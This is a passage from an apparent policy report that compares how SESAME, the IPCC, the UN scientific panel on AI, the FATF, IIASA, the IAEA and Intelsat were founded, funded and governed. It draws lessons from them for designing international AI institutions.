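UNESCO's executive board approved the new centre unanimously in May 2002. The statutes needed six acceptances to take effect, and on 6 January 2003 Matsuura announced that UNESCO had received them. The permanent Council first met that day, replacing the interim one. Rungius names seven founding members: Bahrain, Egypt, Israel, Jordan, Pakistan, the Palestinian Authority and Turkey. Physics Today's *Official SESAME* (2003) adds Iran, which Rungius lists as joining later. SESAME dates its formal existence from April 2004.

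Working under UNESCO let governments cooperate without dealing with each other directly, and it also helped them politically at home. After a special session of the Council in Jordan, an Iranian deputy science minister described the results in Mehr News Agency's *جزئیات نشست ویژه سزامی تشریح شد/ بحرین از سزامی خارج شد*. He named the members as Iran, Jordan, Egypt, Pakistan, Cyprus, Turkey and Bahrain, leaving out Israel and the Palestinian Authority. He probably could not have done this if Iran had signed a treaty with Israel.

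Bokova and Llewellyn Smith wrote in *How science is changing the map of the Middle East* that SESAME had a chance only with UNESCO's help. Bokova then headed UNESCO and Llewellyn Smith headed SESAME's Council, so both had an interest in saying this. But Schopper's next project gives their claim some support. In 2017 ministers from south-east Europe declared that they wanted a joint research institute on the same model. The project had no parent organisation like UNESCO, and by 2023 the declaration was still its only legal basis.

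The Council elects its president, and all three so far have been former heads of CERN from Germany or Britain, neither of which is a member of SESAME. The members share the vice-presidencies. SESAME announced that a Jordanian and an Israeli were succeeding an Iranian and an Egyptian as vice-presidents in a press release issued after the laboratory's roof collapsed under snow in December 2013.

A neutral president could not calm every dispute. On 31 May 2010, while the Council was meeting in Cairo, Israeli commandos intercepted a Turkish ship taking aid to Gaza. In *We cannot let diplomatic conflicts stop scientists from working together* (The National, 2026), Llewellyn Smith, then president, credits the Turkish delegate with easing the tension.

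### What UNESCO could not supply

The statutes require UNESCO to keep the founding documents, give legal and administrative help, encourage states to join and help raise funds, but they do not require it to pay anything. Members owed no contributions until Jordan had promised the building and Germany the machine.

This might have been enough to rebuild BESSY I, as originally planned. But scientists objected that such an old design would be useful only for training, and in 2004 the project's leaders decided to build a new main ring and use the Berlin parts only to feed electrons into it. The members had joined without expecting to pay for construction. When Llewellyn Smith became president in 2008, SESAME had a building and a design, but no money for equipment.

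By 2011 the funding gap was $35 million, according to the American Physical Society. In March 2012 Iran, Israel, Jordan and Turkey promised $5 million each. Israel had offered first, on condition that others did the same. Lausi, Gillies and Heuer (2025) write in *SESAME* that outside donors then became more willing to contribute. Heuer is the current president of the Council, and Lausi works at the laboratory.

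| Source | Main contributions to building and equipping SESAME |
|---|---|
| Jordan | Land, building and $5 million |
| Israel and Turkey | $5 million each |
| Iran | $5 million promised, not paid |
| Germany | Parts of BESSY I; parts for beamlines, the stations where experiments take place |
| UNESCO's Director-General | $400,000 towards dismantling BESSY I |
| European Union | €5 million for magnets; 5 million Jordanian dinars for a solar power plant; a beamline |
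| Italy | €1 million for accelerating equipment, then a guest house and beamline parts |
| Switzerland and the United Kingdom | Beamline parts |

The EU paid the magnet money to CERN, which managed the work, and the solar money to Jordan's government. Iran found no similar way to make its payments. Llewellyn Smith writes that, because of sanctions, Iran has not paid its $5 million and also owes $10.5 million in regular contributions. Those overdue contributions equal more than a year and a half of SESAME's $6.6 million annual budget, of which members typically pay only a fraction.

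Under the statutes, a member loses its vote when it owes more than the current year's contribution, and counts as having left after four years without paying. The Council can make an exception if the cause is beyond the member's control. Iran presumably remains a member through this clause, which lets a sanctioned state stay but brings in no money. According to the Iranian deputy minister, the Council also waived Pakistan's fee for 2010 after floods there. He also said that Bahrain was out after three years of non-payment, although the later press release about the roof still listed it as a member. Bahrain has since left.

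The solar plant has helped SESAME's budget more than any member's contribution. It saved $22.6 million in electricity costs between March 2019 and 2026, and Llewellyn Smith says SESAME could not operate without it.

UNESCO could not protect scientists either. Middle East Eye reported that two Iranians who worked on the project were assassinated before it opened. The statutes provide for help with visiting researchers' travel and housing but do not mention their safety. Getting into Jordan was also harder than the founders had hoped. SESAME's director, Khaled Toukan, said in The Irish Times' *Synchotron shines a light in the darkness of the Middle East* that citizens of all the different countries could come, but the Iranian deputy minister had earlier complained of visa delays for people his country wanted to send for training.

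### Who still takes part

SESAME opened on 16 May 2017 and received its first users in July 2018. Israel's science minister missed the opening because of a dispute with Jordan over a killing in East Jerusalem, but Israel remained a member.

No member has left during the region's wars since 2023, including the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. The ESRF, the European synchrotron in Grenoble, hosted the Council's 48th meeting on 19 and 20 May 2026 and listed the same eight members, but did not say which sent delegates (ESRF, 2026). Pakistan may be the next to leave. Lausi and colleagues reported in September 2025 that it was inclined to do so.

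It is less clear who pays. Llewellyn Smith names only Iran as a debtor and says that members with small science budgets often struggle. Turkey has paid for a beamline, the first that any member has built, and part of the beamline's time is reserved for Turkish researchers. This gives SESAME another instrument but also suggests that a member may find it easier to fund equipment for its own scientists than a common budget.

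Demand for the machine has held up. In July 2026 SESAME had 69 staff, which Llewellyn Smith considers too few, and 2,315 registered users, 1,893 of them based in member countries. Researchers have recently submitted about 150 proposals every six months, and reviewers accept 50 to 60 per cent. The number of publications rose from 133 in March 2025 to more than 170 by July 2026. These figures do not show how many registered users visit, or how often Israelis and Iranians work there at the same time.

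No full member has joined SESAME since its early years, and new support has come mostly from outside the membership. The United Arab Emirates, which had belonged to the interim council, joined as an observer in 2021 (UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *UAE joins SESAME as member with observer status*, 2021). Germany announced in November 2025 that it would apply to become an associate member, a status between observer and full member (COGERIL, *Germany to become Associate Member of SESAME*). It has since signed the agreement in Berlin and become the first associate member, according to Khaberni's *ألمانيا عضو منتسب في المركز الدولي لضوء السنكروترون (سيسامي)*.

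SESAME has kept adversaries in one organisation, but there is little evidence that it has improved their relations. Lausi and colleagues write that it has brought excellent science to the region, but that its second objective, peaceful cooperation, "remains elusive". They are close to the laboratory, so this is probably a fair assessment. In a summary published by S4D4C, the project she worked for, Rungius argues that SESAME will do most for diplomacy if it concentrates on research, because some people see talk of building bridges as a political agenda.

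### Why it took twenty years

SESAME took far longer than CERN to get from proposal to working machine, but most of the extra time came after the organisation was founded.

| Step | CERN | SESAME |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | December 1949 | November 1997 |
| First conference of governments | December 1951 | June 1999 |
| Organisation formally exists | September 1954 | April 2004 |
| First accelerator in use | 1957 | 2017 |

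CERN took a little under five years to go from proposal to legal existence, and SESAME took about six and a half. That is a small difference for a group that included Iran and Israel. CERN then had an accelerator running within about three years, while SESAME needed thirteen.

Toukan (2024), in *Herwig Schopper*, calls SESAME the more challenging of the two because of the region's persistent political crises. SESAME lost Iran's money for political reasons. But Llewellyn Smith says that lack of funds was the major problem and that, sanctions aside, political disputes threatened the work only a few times. Changing the design also took time, but the delay would have mattered less if someone had been ready to pay for the new ring.

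The founding rules help to explain the shortage. CERN's convention could not take effect until states covering 75 per cent of the cost had joined, while SESAME needed only six of the parties listed in its annex to accept, however little they could pay. The annex also listed Germany, France, Japan, Britain and the United States, but all five became observers, which have no vote and contribute only what they choose.

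SESAME could survive the delay because synchrotrons become outdated slowly. A ring designed in the early 2000s was still good enough for research in 2018. If a joint AI laboratory waited thirteen years for its equipment, nothing in its original plan would still be useful. A laboratory whose members included rivals could copy SESAME's wording on membership and its practice of having a neutral president, but it would also need CERN's rule on costs and an agreed way for a member under sanctions to pay.

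## Bodies founded without a new treaty

CERN, SESAME and the computing centre in Rome all had to wait while governments accepted a founding text one at a time. Founders can avoid that wait if existing organisations create the body by their own decision, leaders announce it at a summit, or scientific academies sign a charter among themselves. Each method has produced an organisation that is now more than 35 years old, so a body can last without a treaty. But no treaty obliges any state to fund these organisations or stay in them.

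### How two UN agencies created the climate panel

Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, reconstructs how a dispute between UN environment officials and the United States led to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In 1985, scientists meeting in Villach, Austria, agreed that the first half of the 21st century would bring more warming than people had ever experienced. Mostafa Tolba, who ran the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), had just helped negotiate a convention on the ozone layer and wanted another on climate. He wrote to the US Secretary of State to urge action.

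In July 1986 UNEP, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the International Council of Scientific Unions each nominated two experts to an Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases. Starting the group required only these six people and an agreement between the three secretariats. But it had no budget and did not have to report to anyone, even its sponsors' governing bodies. Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist in the group, recalled that it had "no money and no muscle". Another observer compared the six members to private consultants.

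In Washington, government agencies disagreed over Tolba's letter. The Department of Energy rejected the Villach findings because government officials had not prepared them. The White House thought the science too uncertain to justify expensive measures. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department favoured a convention, but wanted governments involved in the science first. The agencies compromised by recommending an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the evidence. The compromise gave the Department of Energy its official experts, gave the White House time, and made a later convention more likely.

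The United States then took the idea to WMO, where it had a lot of influence as the UN system's largest funder. Around the start of June 1987, WMO's executive council asked for such a mechanism. UNEP's governing council followed on 17 June and urged Tolba to respond positively, according to UNEP's *Global climate change* (1987). American officials worked on the design for months, and in March 1988 WMO's Secretary-General wrote to ask governments whether they wanted to take part. Later that year the executive council agreed to create the panel. Its resolution, WMO's *Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (1988), gave the panel the tasks of assessing the science and formulating "realistic response strategies", and required it to report to both agencies. Representatives of 35 governments attended the first session in Geneva on 9–11 November 1988, 17 months after WMO's first request.

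Agrawala's account supports only part of Johnson's argument that international officials shaped the IPCC against the wishes of states. Tolba forced a decision, but American agencies designed much of the IPCC, and they and WMO reportedly wanted to stop him from controlling climate policy as he had controlled ozone policy. Skodvin, in *Origin and Design*, thinks the United States probably also wanted more control over any discussion of emission cuts. It got the chair of the working group on response strategies and reportedly used it to argue that there was no urgency.

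The intergovernmental design also had a better justification. Bolin told a sceptical colleague that many developing countries did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had not taken part. Jean Ripert, who chaired the negotiations for the 1992 climate convention, believed that work on the panel had educated many government officials and made them more ready to negotiate. The drawback is that governments approve the summaries of IPCC reports line by line, so critics can describe them as political documents.

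### Open to everyone, funded by a few

States take part in the IPCC without formally joining it. Participation is open to every member of the UN or WMO, currently 195 states, as the IPCC explained in January 2026 after the United States announced its withdrawal. No legislature had voted on joining, and the president needed only a memorandum to withdraw the country. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*, the memorandum defined withdrawal from UN bodies as ceasing to participate or to pay. A later president could presumably bring the country back just as easily.

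WMO and UNEP could in principle close the panel, since their governing bodies created it. Both renewed it in 1990 and 1991, after its first assessment, and have endorsed its work many times since, according to a list of decisions compiled by the IPCC (2007). The panel is more likely to end for lack of money. Governments and organisations pay into its trust fund voluntarily. The United States gave about $1.7 million a year under President Biden and has given nothing under President Trump, according to the Lowy Institute's *An IPCC funding crisis threatens the Asia-Pacific*. In 2025 the fund spent 6.9 million Swiss francs and received 3.8 million. The IPCC (2026) warned its members that the fund will be empty by the end of 2028, before the current set of reports is finished, if contributions stay at their 2025 level and spending follows the budget.

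These are small sums for 195 governments. Severe cuts, including moving every meeting online, would also keep the fund solvent. But most of the money helps representatives of poorer countries attend meetings, so the savings would come largely from reducing their participation, which Bolin thought the panel needed in order to be believed.

Deciding by consensus is another weakness. IPCC members have argued for nearly three years about when to publish the next reports, according to *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026). Many rich countries, small islands and the poorest states want them in time for the UN climate talks of November 2028. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya want more time, which some participants regard as stalling. On 4 December 2026 members agreed a budget for 2027 but again postponed a decision on the timetable (Down To Earth, *IPCC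 breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, 2026).

### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The UN has since used its own authority to create a panel on AI, whose design avoids some of these problems. An advisory body to the UN Secretary-General proposed the panel, according to Minkara of the UN's Washington information centre. UN members accepted the proposal in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy. Spain and Costa Rica then led eleven months of negotiations over the panel's terms.

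On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting for governments and others. The panel reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI and publishes a report every year. Its reports may inform policy but not prescribe it, and the panel's remit excludes military AI.

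The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The resolution required the Secretary-General to hold an open call for candidates, weigh their expertise, geography and gender, and recommend a list to the Assembly. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff are ineligible. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests. More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technologies office reviewed the candidates, according to the Inquirer.

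The Assembly had adopted the resolution without a vote, but on 12 February 2026 the United States requested a recorded vote on the Secretary-General's list of nominees. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The other 72 of the 193 members did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said helped to run a large state-owned bank.

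The United States objected to the UN's role in AI itself. The US delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. She also said her government would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the selection had not been transparent. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the United States had let the founding resolution pass six months earlier, but at the same meeting it forced a vote on a different resolution and cast the only vote against it.

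The United States objected to the appointments but could not block them, because the General Assembly needed only a majority to approve them. It could have blocked them in a body that decided by consensus.

### Its first assessment

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July, days before the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. The report covers seven areas, from technical progress and the economy to human rights and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel found that AI's capabilities were growing faster than scientists' understanding of them, and that there were few methods for controlling highly autonomous systems. Most countries, including some rich ones, lacked the expertise to assess the most capable models, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits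 and big risks from AI*. The panel plans a fuller report for 2027.

The panel's co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Ressa told reporters that the panel had included only findings with broad scientific agreement (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026). This caution makes the report harder to attack, but it may also delay warnings about new risks, since agreement usually comes after the evidence has built up. The panel itself pointed out that by then it may be too late to act.

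The panel published its first report four months after its first meeting, while the IPCC took nearly two years. The panel was faster partly because its report was preliminary and partly because its members do not need governments to approve their text. This is probably the right choice for a technology that changes every few months, but it gives the panel somewhat less authority. A government that has approved an IPCC summary cannot easily disown it, and neither the United States nor China has approved anything in the AI report.

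The AI panel only partly repeats the mistake of the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, whose experts also served in a personal capacity. The General Assembly appointed the AI panel's members, can question its co-chairs up to twice a year, and hears about its findings at the Dialogue. Governments therefore know what the panel is doing, whereas they often did not know what the six climate advisers were doing. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies lose authority when they fail to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy.

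Access to information could be a bigger problem. According to the report, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, and companies in these two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. The resolution does not oblige any company or government to give data to the panel. The panel can review published research, but for anything else it depends on companies and governments choosing to cooperate. The United States, the government with the most influence over the leading companies, voted against the panel.

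The resolution provides no new UN money either. The UN Secretariat has to support the panel "within existing resources", and states, companies and foundations may make voluntary contributions, which must be public. The General Assembly can end the panel by the same kind of majority that created it. It may decide on the panel's future at its session beginning in September 2027, before the members' terms end in February 2029. The resolution sets no expiry date, so the panel would not automatically close if the Assembly failed to agree at that session.

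### A paragraph in a summit declaration

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) started faster than either panel. In July 1989 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, met in Paris and issued a long declaration on subjects ranging from debt to forests. In the section on drugs, they called for a "financial action task force" made up of summit participants and other interested countries. It was to review cooperation against money laundering (disguising the origin of criminal profits) and propose improvements. France was to convene the first meeting, and the task force was to report by April 1990.

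That short passage contained a task, a convenor and a deadline, and the participants kept to them. They first met on 18 September 1989 (Zagaris, 1989, *G-7 Financial Action Task Force Prepares for Recommendations*) and published their report on 19 April 1990. The original 16 members were the G7 countries, eight other rich countries and the European Commission. The British Chancellor, John Major, said in a parliamentary answer that experts from the International Monetary Fund and two other international organisations had also contributed (Hansard, 1990). The Fund probably only gave advice, since Johnson found no real role for it in the founding.

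The report set out forty Recommendations for states, including making money laundering a crime and requiring banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. The FATF has since revised them several times, most thoroughly in 2012, and now also works against the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) was officially temporary for thirty years. Governments renewed its mandate for a few years at a time until April 2019, when ministers agreed to make it open-ended, still without writing a treaty (FATF, 2019). The FATF has no binding founding document, and its mandate avoids the word "parties", as the legal commentary *Financial Action Task Force Mandate 2012-2020* (2015) points out. The ministers of its member states could therefore change or close the FATF without asking a parliament. Members pay for it, and its small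 secretariat works at the OECD's headquarters in Paris, but the OECD does not control the FATF.

The FATF's existing members choose whom to admit after a review of each candidate. Russia joined in 2003, China in 2007, India in 2010 and Saudi Arabia in 2019. Indonesia became the fortieth member in 2023. That year the FATF suspended Russia over the invasion of Ukraine, but kept it on the list of members.

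### Do the reviews and lists work?

FATF members check one another. A team of experts from several countries compares a state's laws with the Recommendations, visits the country to find out whether the laws work in practice, and grades both. The members then discuss the team's draft report and publish it. The FATF may put a state with serious gaps on a public list for closer monitoring, usually called the grey list, with a plan and deadlines for fixing them. It puts the worst cases on a black list and asks all countries to take special precautions when dealing with them.

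The system reaches far beyond its members. By 2019, 205 countries and territories had committed to the standards and agreed to reviews, according to IFC Review's *FATF* (2019). Regional partner bodies, such as the one for eastern and southern Africa, review most of them. Most of these governments therefore follow rules written by a much smaller group in which they have no seat of their own.

The FATF cannot fine anyone, but its lists put pressure on countries because banks act on them. A bank in New York or London that deals with a listed country has to do more checks and risks trouble with its own regulator, so it may charge more or stop doing business there. When the FATF listed 15 places as uncooperative in 2000, the G7 countries issued coordinated warnings to their banks. The FATF added eight more in 2001, and by October 2006 all 23 had changed their laws enough to come off the list.

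Later research supports the view that lists change laws. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Julia Morse found that listed countries were quicker to criminalise the financing of terrorism. In the IMF working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. The exact number deserves some caution, because the effect is very large and listed countries often have other economic problems at the same time, but it still explains why finance ministers take the list seriously.

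It is much harder to show that the new laws reduce crime. The FATF's ministers have admitted in a published declaration that few countries can fully show that accurate information about the real owners of companies is available to the authorities. Hidden ownership is one of the oldest and most important problems in money laundering, since criminals often hide behind companies. A government under pressure can pass a law in months, but enforcing it takes trained investigators and some willingness to prosecute powerful people. There are no reliable figures on how much money criminals launder, so nobody can say by how much the FATF has reduced it.

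The lists also work best on states that need foreign banks and have little influence over them. North Korea, which has few financial links left to lose, has not complied. No G7 country has ever been on a list. In 2016 reviewers gave the United States the lowest grade for information on company owners. Congress later passed a disclosure law, which the review may have helped to produce. The law took effect in stages from 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury undid most of it by exempting American companies.

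The FATF therefore changes laws in small and medium-sized economies, but its effect on enforcement and on its most powerful members is much less certain. This matters for proposals to model an AI body on the FATF, because its lists have had the least effect on the states that develop the most advanced AI systems. An AI body would also need an equivalent of the banks that act on the FATF's lists.

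### Academies in place of governments

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) had to bring together governments that could not easily sign agreements with each other. In 1966 President Lyndon Johnson asked McGeorge Bundy, his former national security adviser, to explore a joint research centre with the Soviet Union. Bundy's counterpart was Jermen Gvishiani, a senior Soviet science official and the prime minister's son-in-law. They settled on systems analysis, which uses mathematical models to study how the parts of a large problem, such as energy supply or water pollution, affect one another. Industrial countries on both sides had these problems and could research them together without sharing military secrets.

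East Germany was the main legal difficulty. The Soviet Union wanted it to take part, but the United States, Britain and West Germany did not recognise it as a state, and signing a treaty with it might have suggested that they did. Scientific organisations therefore signed instead of governments. On 4 October 1972, at the Royal Society in London, organisations from 12 countries signed IIASA's charter, including East Germany's Academy of Sciences and West Germany's Max Planck Society. The two German states did not sign the treaty normalising their own relations until eleven weeks later.

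No government was a member of IIASA under its charter, which went further than SESAME's later wording on membership. But governments had approved the project and supplied most of the money. The American and Soviet academies paid equal shares, the largest of any members. Gvishiani chaired the council, and the American decision theorist Howard Raiffa became the first director. Austria, which was neutral, restored a former imperial palace at Laxenburg, near Vienna, and rented it to the institute for a symbolic sum.

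This took six years, longer than CERN needed to go from proposal to treaty. Leaving governments out of the charter removed one obstacle, but Bundy and Gvishiani still had to agree on a subject, a site and a budget while the United States was fighting in Vietnam and Soviet troops were occupying Czechoslovakia. Each country has one member organisation, and the council of these organisations decides on new members and the institute's future.

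The charter allowed American participation to continue when relations worsened again. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration stopped paying for American membership, partly because it worried that the Soviet Union was gaining more technical knowledge than it gave. The National Academy of Sciences withdrew at the end of 1982. If the United States itself had been the member, its participation would have ended. Instead, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private learned society near Boston, took over the seat and raised money from foundations and other private donors. The institute had to cut spending, but Americans and Soviets continued to work there together, and US government funding later returned.

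IIASA is still at Laxenburg, but its rescue by a private society would be hard to repeat on a larger scale. It needed offices, researchers and some computing, which foundations could help to pay for. A private society could not have rescued CERN in the same way, and it could not pay for the computers an advanced AI laboratory needs.

### Speed, authority and fragility

| | IPCC | UN panel on AI | FATF | IIASA |
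|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | WMO and UNEP, at American urging | UN General Assembly | G7 leaders | Scientific organisations from 12 countries, with their governments' approval |
| From first formal decision to first meeting | 17 months | 17 months | 2 months | 6 years from proposal to charter |
| Automatic members | All UN and WMO members may take part | None; 40 individuals | None; members choose | None; members choose |
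| Who pays | Voluntary donors | Existing UN resources and voluntary donors | Members | Member organisations, mostly with public money |
| Who can close it | WMO and UNEP | UN General Assembly | Members' ministers | Its council |

The FATF was fastest because its founders were few, already agreed on the problem and did not have to consult anyone else. The two UN panels took equally long to get from a decision in principle to a first meeting, even though one needed governments to send delegates and the other needed 40 experts. Most of that time went into settling the terms. Founders who avoid a treaty also avoid years of ratification like those that followed the signing of the Rome centre's convention, but they still have to negotiate what the organisation will do and who will belong to it.

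The FATF also has the most influence over governments, although it has no more legal power than the others. The pressure comes from existing banks and regulators. The IPCC's authority comes from the governments that approve its summaries, which is why its disputes about timing are so bitter. The AI panel has to rely on its members' reputations and the UN's name. A treaty would not give it much more authority, because a state can ignore a scientific report even if it has ratified the treaty that set up the panel.

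A treaty would help with funding. The IPCC's largest donor could stop paying without breaking any obligation, and the AI panel begins with less dedicated funding than the IPCC has now. The FATF's funding has been safer because its members are rich, its secretariat is small, and finance ministers have a direct interest in it. Voluntary funding can work for a panel that costs a few million a year if it has several large donors. A joint laboratory has to order equipment and hire staff years ahead, so it needs legally binding contributions like those CERN's convention secured.

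## Organisations founded by a leading state: the IAEA, Intelsat and WAICO

UNESCO could bring governments together to plan CERN and SESAME, but it had little money and no accelerators to offer them. A state that leads in a technology can offer the technology itself, and other governments may join its organisation to get some of it. During the Cold War, the United States founded the nuclear agency IAEA (1957) and the satellite organisation Intelsat (1964) this way. China has followed with the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), whose founding agreement governments signed in July 2026. Such founders usually want to keep some control, so much of the bargaining is about seats and votes.

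### From Eisenhower's speech to the IAEA's statute

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the IAEA to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. The Soviet Union had tested a nuclear bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952, and an American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under international ownership had failed. Under Eisenhower's more modest plan, governments would each give some of their uranium and other nuclear material to an agency linked to the UN. The agency would guard the material and supply it for medicine, farming and electricity, so it could no longer be used in bombs.

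The United States first discussed the plan privately with the Soviet Union. In April 1954 Moscow replied that governments should begin by renouncing the use of nuclear weapons. It also warned, correctly, that reactors meant for electricity would produce material for bombs.

The United States went ahead anyway, working on a statute with Britain, France and Canada, then bringing in Australia, Belgium, Portugal and South Africa, which produced uranium at home or in their colonies. The other seven governments were all friendly to the United States, and most of the eight expected to be suppliers. They sent their draft to other governments in August 1955. David Fischer describes the talks in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997). He took part in them as a South African diplomat and later worked for the IAEA.

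In the General Assembly that autumn, poorer countries complained that the suppliers had written rules for everyone else. By then the Soviet Union had changed its mind and wanted to take part. The group admitted the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India, and the twelve members revised the draft in Washington between February and April 1956. In September, 81 states met at UN headquarters in New York for a conference on the statute. They adopted it unanimously on 23 October and opened it for signature three days later.

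The eight saved time by starting without their rivals and critics, but they admitted the most important of these while the text could still change. As a result, the governments most able to make the conference fail had already helped write the draft.

The statute would enter into force once eighteen states had ratified it, including at least three of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. This took nine months, until 29 July 1957. Like CERN's rule on costs, the requirement kept the organisation from starting without the members it most needed. It was looser than CERN's rule, because any two of the five could stay out without stopping the others.

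The founders also avoided the computing centre's mistake of leaving nobody in charge during ratification. An annex to the statute created a preparatory commission on the day the statute opened for signature. The commission consisted of the twelve negotiating states and six others the conference chose, and it could borrow money from the UN. By the time the IAEA's members first met in Vienna in October 1957, it had prepared a budget and a programme.

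### Seats for the most advanced

The IAEA's main decisions belong to its Board of Governors. The founders could have given the nuclear powers permanent seats and a veto, as in the UN Security Council. They chose a more flexible rule, which reserved seats for states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", including the production of uranium. The original statute provided for 23 seats:

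| Seats | Who filled them |
|---|---|
| 5 | The most advanced states overall: Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States |
| 5 | The most advanced state in each region without one of those five: Australia, Brazil, India, Japan and South Africa |
| 2 | Other uranium producers, from among Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal |
| 1 | A supplier of technical assistance |
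| 10 | States elected by the General Conference, in which every member has a vote |

The outgoing Board chose the holders of the first thirteen seats, and the preparatory commission chose them for the first Board. The governments already in charge therefore decided who counted as advanced. Thirteen seats were one more than a majority, so the ten elected members could not outvote the thirteen if they voted together. They would not always do so, because they included both Cold War camps and India.

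Each governor has one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority and the budget needs two thirds, so the United States and Russia can each lose a vote. The statute does not name the original five, but none of them has ever lost its seat. In 1977, however, the Board gave South Africa's seat to Egypt because of apartheid, although South Africa's nuclear industry was more advanced. Governments apply the "most advanced" test, and they can consider politics as well as technology.

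This rule has lasted better than a list of named countries would have. The Board now has 35 members and reserves places for the ten most advanced states, up from five, which has made room for countries such as China, a member since 1984. A similar rule for AI would need an agreed measure, such as computing power or the quality of a country's models, and governments would probably argue over it every year.

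### What each side gained

The United States gained a system for inspecting nuclear projects in other countries. The IAEA's statute allowed it to check that projects it had assisted, or that governments had placed under its supervision, served no military purpose. American weapons plants were exempt. The United States also gained prestige and better prospects for its reactor exporters, and an American, the Republican congressman Sterling Cole, became the first Director General.

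The Soviet Union, which could also keep its weapons plants closed to inspectors, got a secure seat beside the Western powers in a body they had first planned without it. The uranium producers got their own seats on the Board. Poorer countries got ten elected seats and a promise of technical help.

India, which wanted the help, objected to the inspections. Homi Bhabha, who led its atomic programme, argued that they would apply only to countries that needed assistance, and not to those with their own supplies. The conference compromised over plutonium, which reactors produce and which can be used in bombs. A state could keep what it needed for its research and reactors, under inspection, but the IAEA could require it to deposit the rest.

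Eisenhower's pool of nuclear material, the original reason for founding the IAEA, achieved very little. The United States offered 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. The Soviet Union offered 50 kilograms and Britain 20. But the United States was also supplying friendly governments under dozens of bilateral agreements, so they had little reason to apply to the IAEA. An organisation will struggle to become important if its founder provides the same benefits bilaterally.

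Inspections became the IAEA's central task only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons agreed to inspections of all their nuclear material. People who want an "IAEA for AI" generally mean this inspection system, which developed long after the agency was founded. The founding agreement was easier to reach because it required so little of the states that had nuclear weapons.

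### Why the United States shared its satellites

In August 1964, the United States agreed to own a worldwide communications satellite network jointly with its allies, although it had launched the first communications satellite in 1958 and could have built a network alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why it chose joint ownership. Forethought, a research organisation, recommends Intelsat as one possible model for an international AI project, so it has some reason to stress what went well. But the paper also makes clear how much control the United States kept.

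The United States founded Intelsat mainly because of its rivalry with the Soviet Union. In April 1961 Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, and two days later President John Kennedy asked his aides how America could win the space race. They suggested a moon landing and a global satellite system. A shared system that reached poor countries would also spread American influence there.

If the government did nothing, the telephone company AT&T was likely to build a satellite network first. AT&T handled almost all American international calls and had told regulators in 1960 that it wanted its own satellites. Officials expected it to concentrate on the profitable routes to Europe. AT&T was also working on satellites that would move across the sky and need expensive ground stations to track them. The armed forces preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the Earth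 and work with simpler stations.

In August 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build a global communications satellite system with other countries. Telephone and telegraph companies could own half the shares and the public could own the other half, and the President appointed three of the fifteen directors. Within a month the US government decided to keep the UN and developing countries out of the negotiations. It feared that the Soviet Union would use the UN to cause delay and that developing countries would insist on one vote per state.

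The Europeans had to be included in the Intelsat negotiations because satellites threatened their cable and radio networks. The United States insisted on inviting Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. The Europeans negotiated as a bloc and considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology. They still had some bargaining power, because a satellite could not carry a call between two countries without ground stations in both.

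The result was a pair of interim agreements in August 1964, one between governments and the other between the bodies that would run the service. The intergovernmental agreement needed only two governments to take effect, which it did at once. The United States joined by executive agreement, so the Senate did not have to vote.

Each member invested in the system and paid to use it. In return it received satellite service, a share of the income, the right to own its ground stations, and free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data. Its companies could win contracts in proportion to its investment, but only if their price and quality were competitive. COMSAT managed the system.

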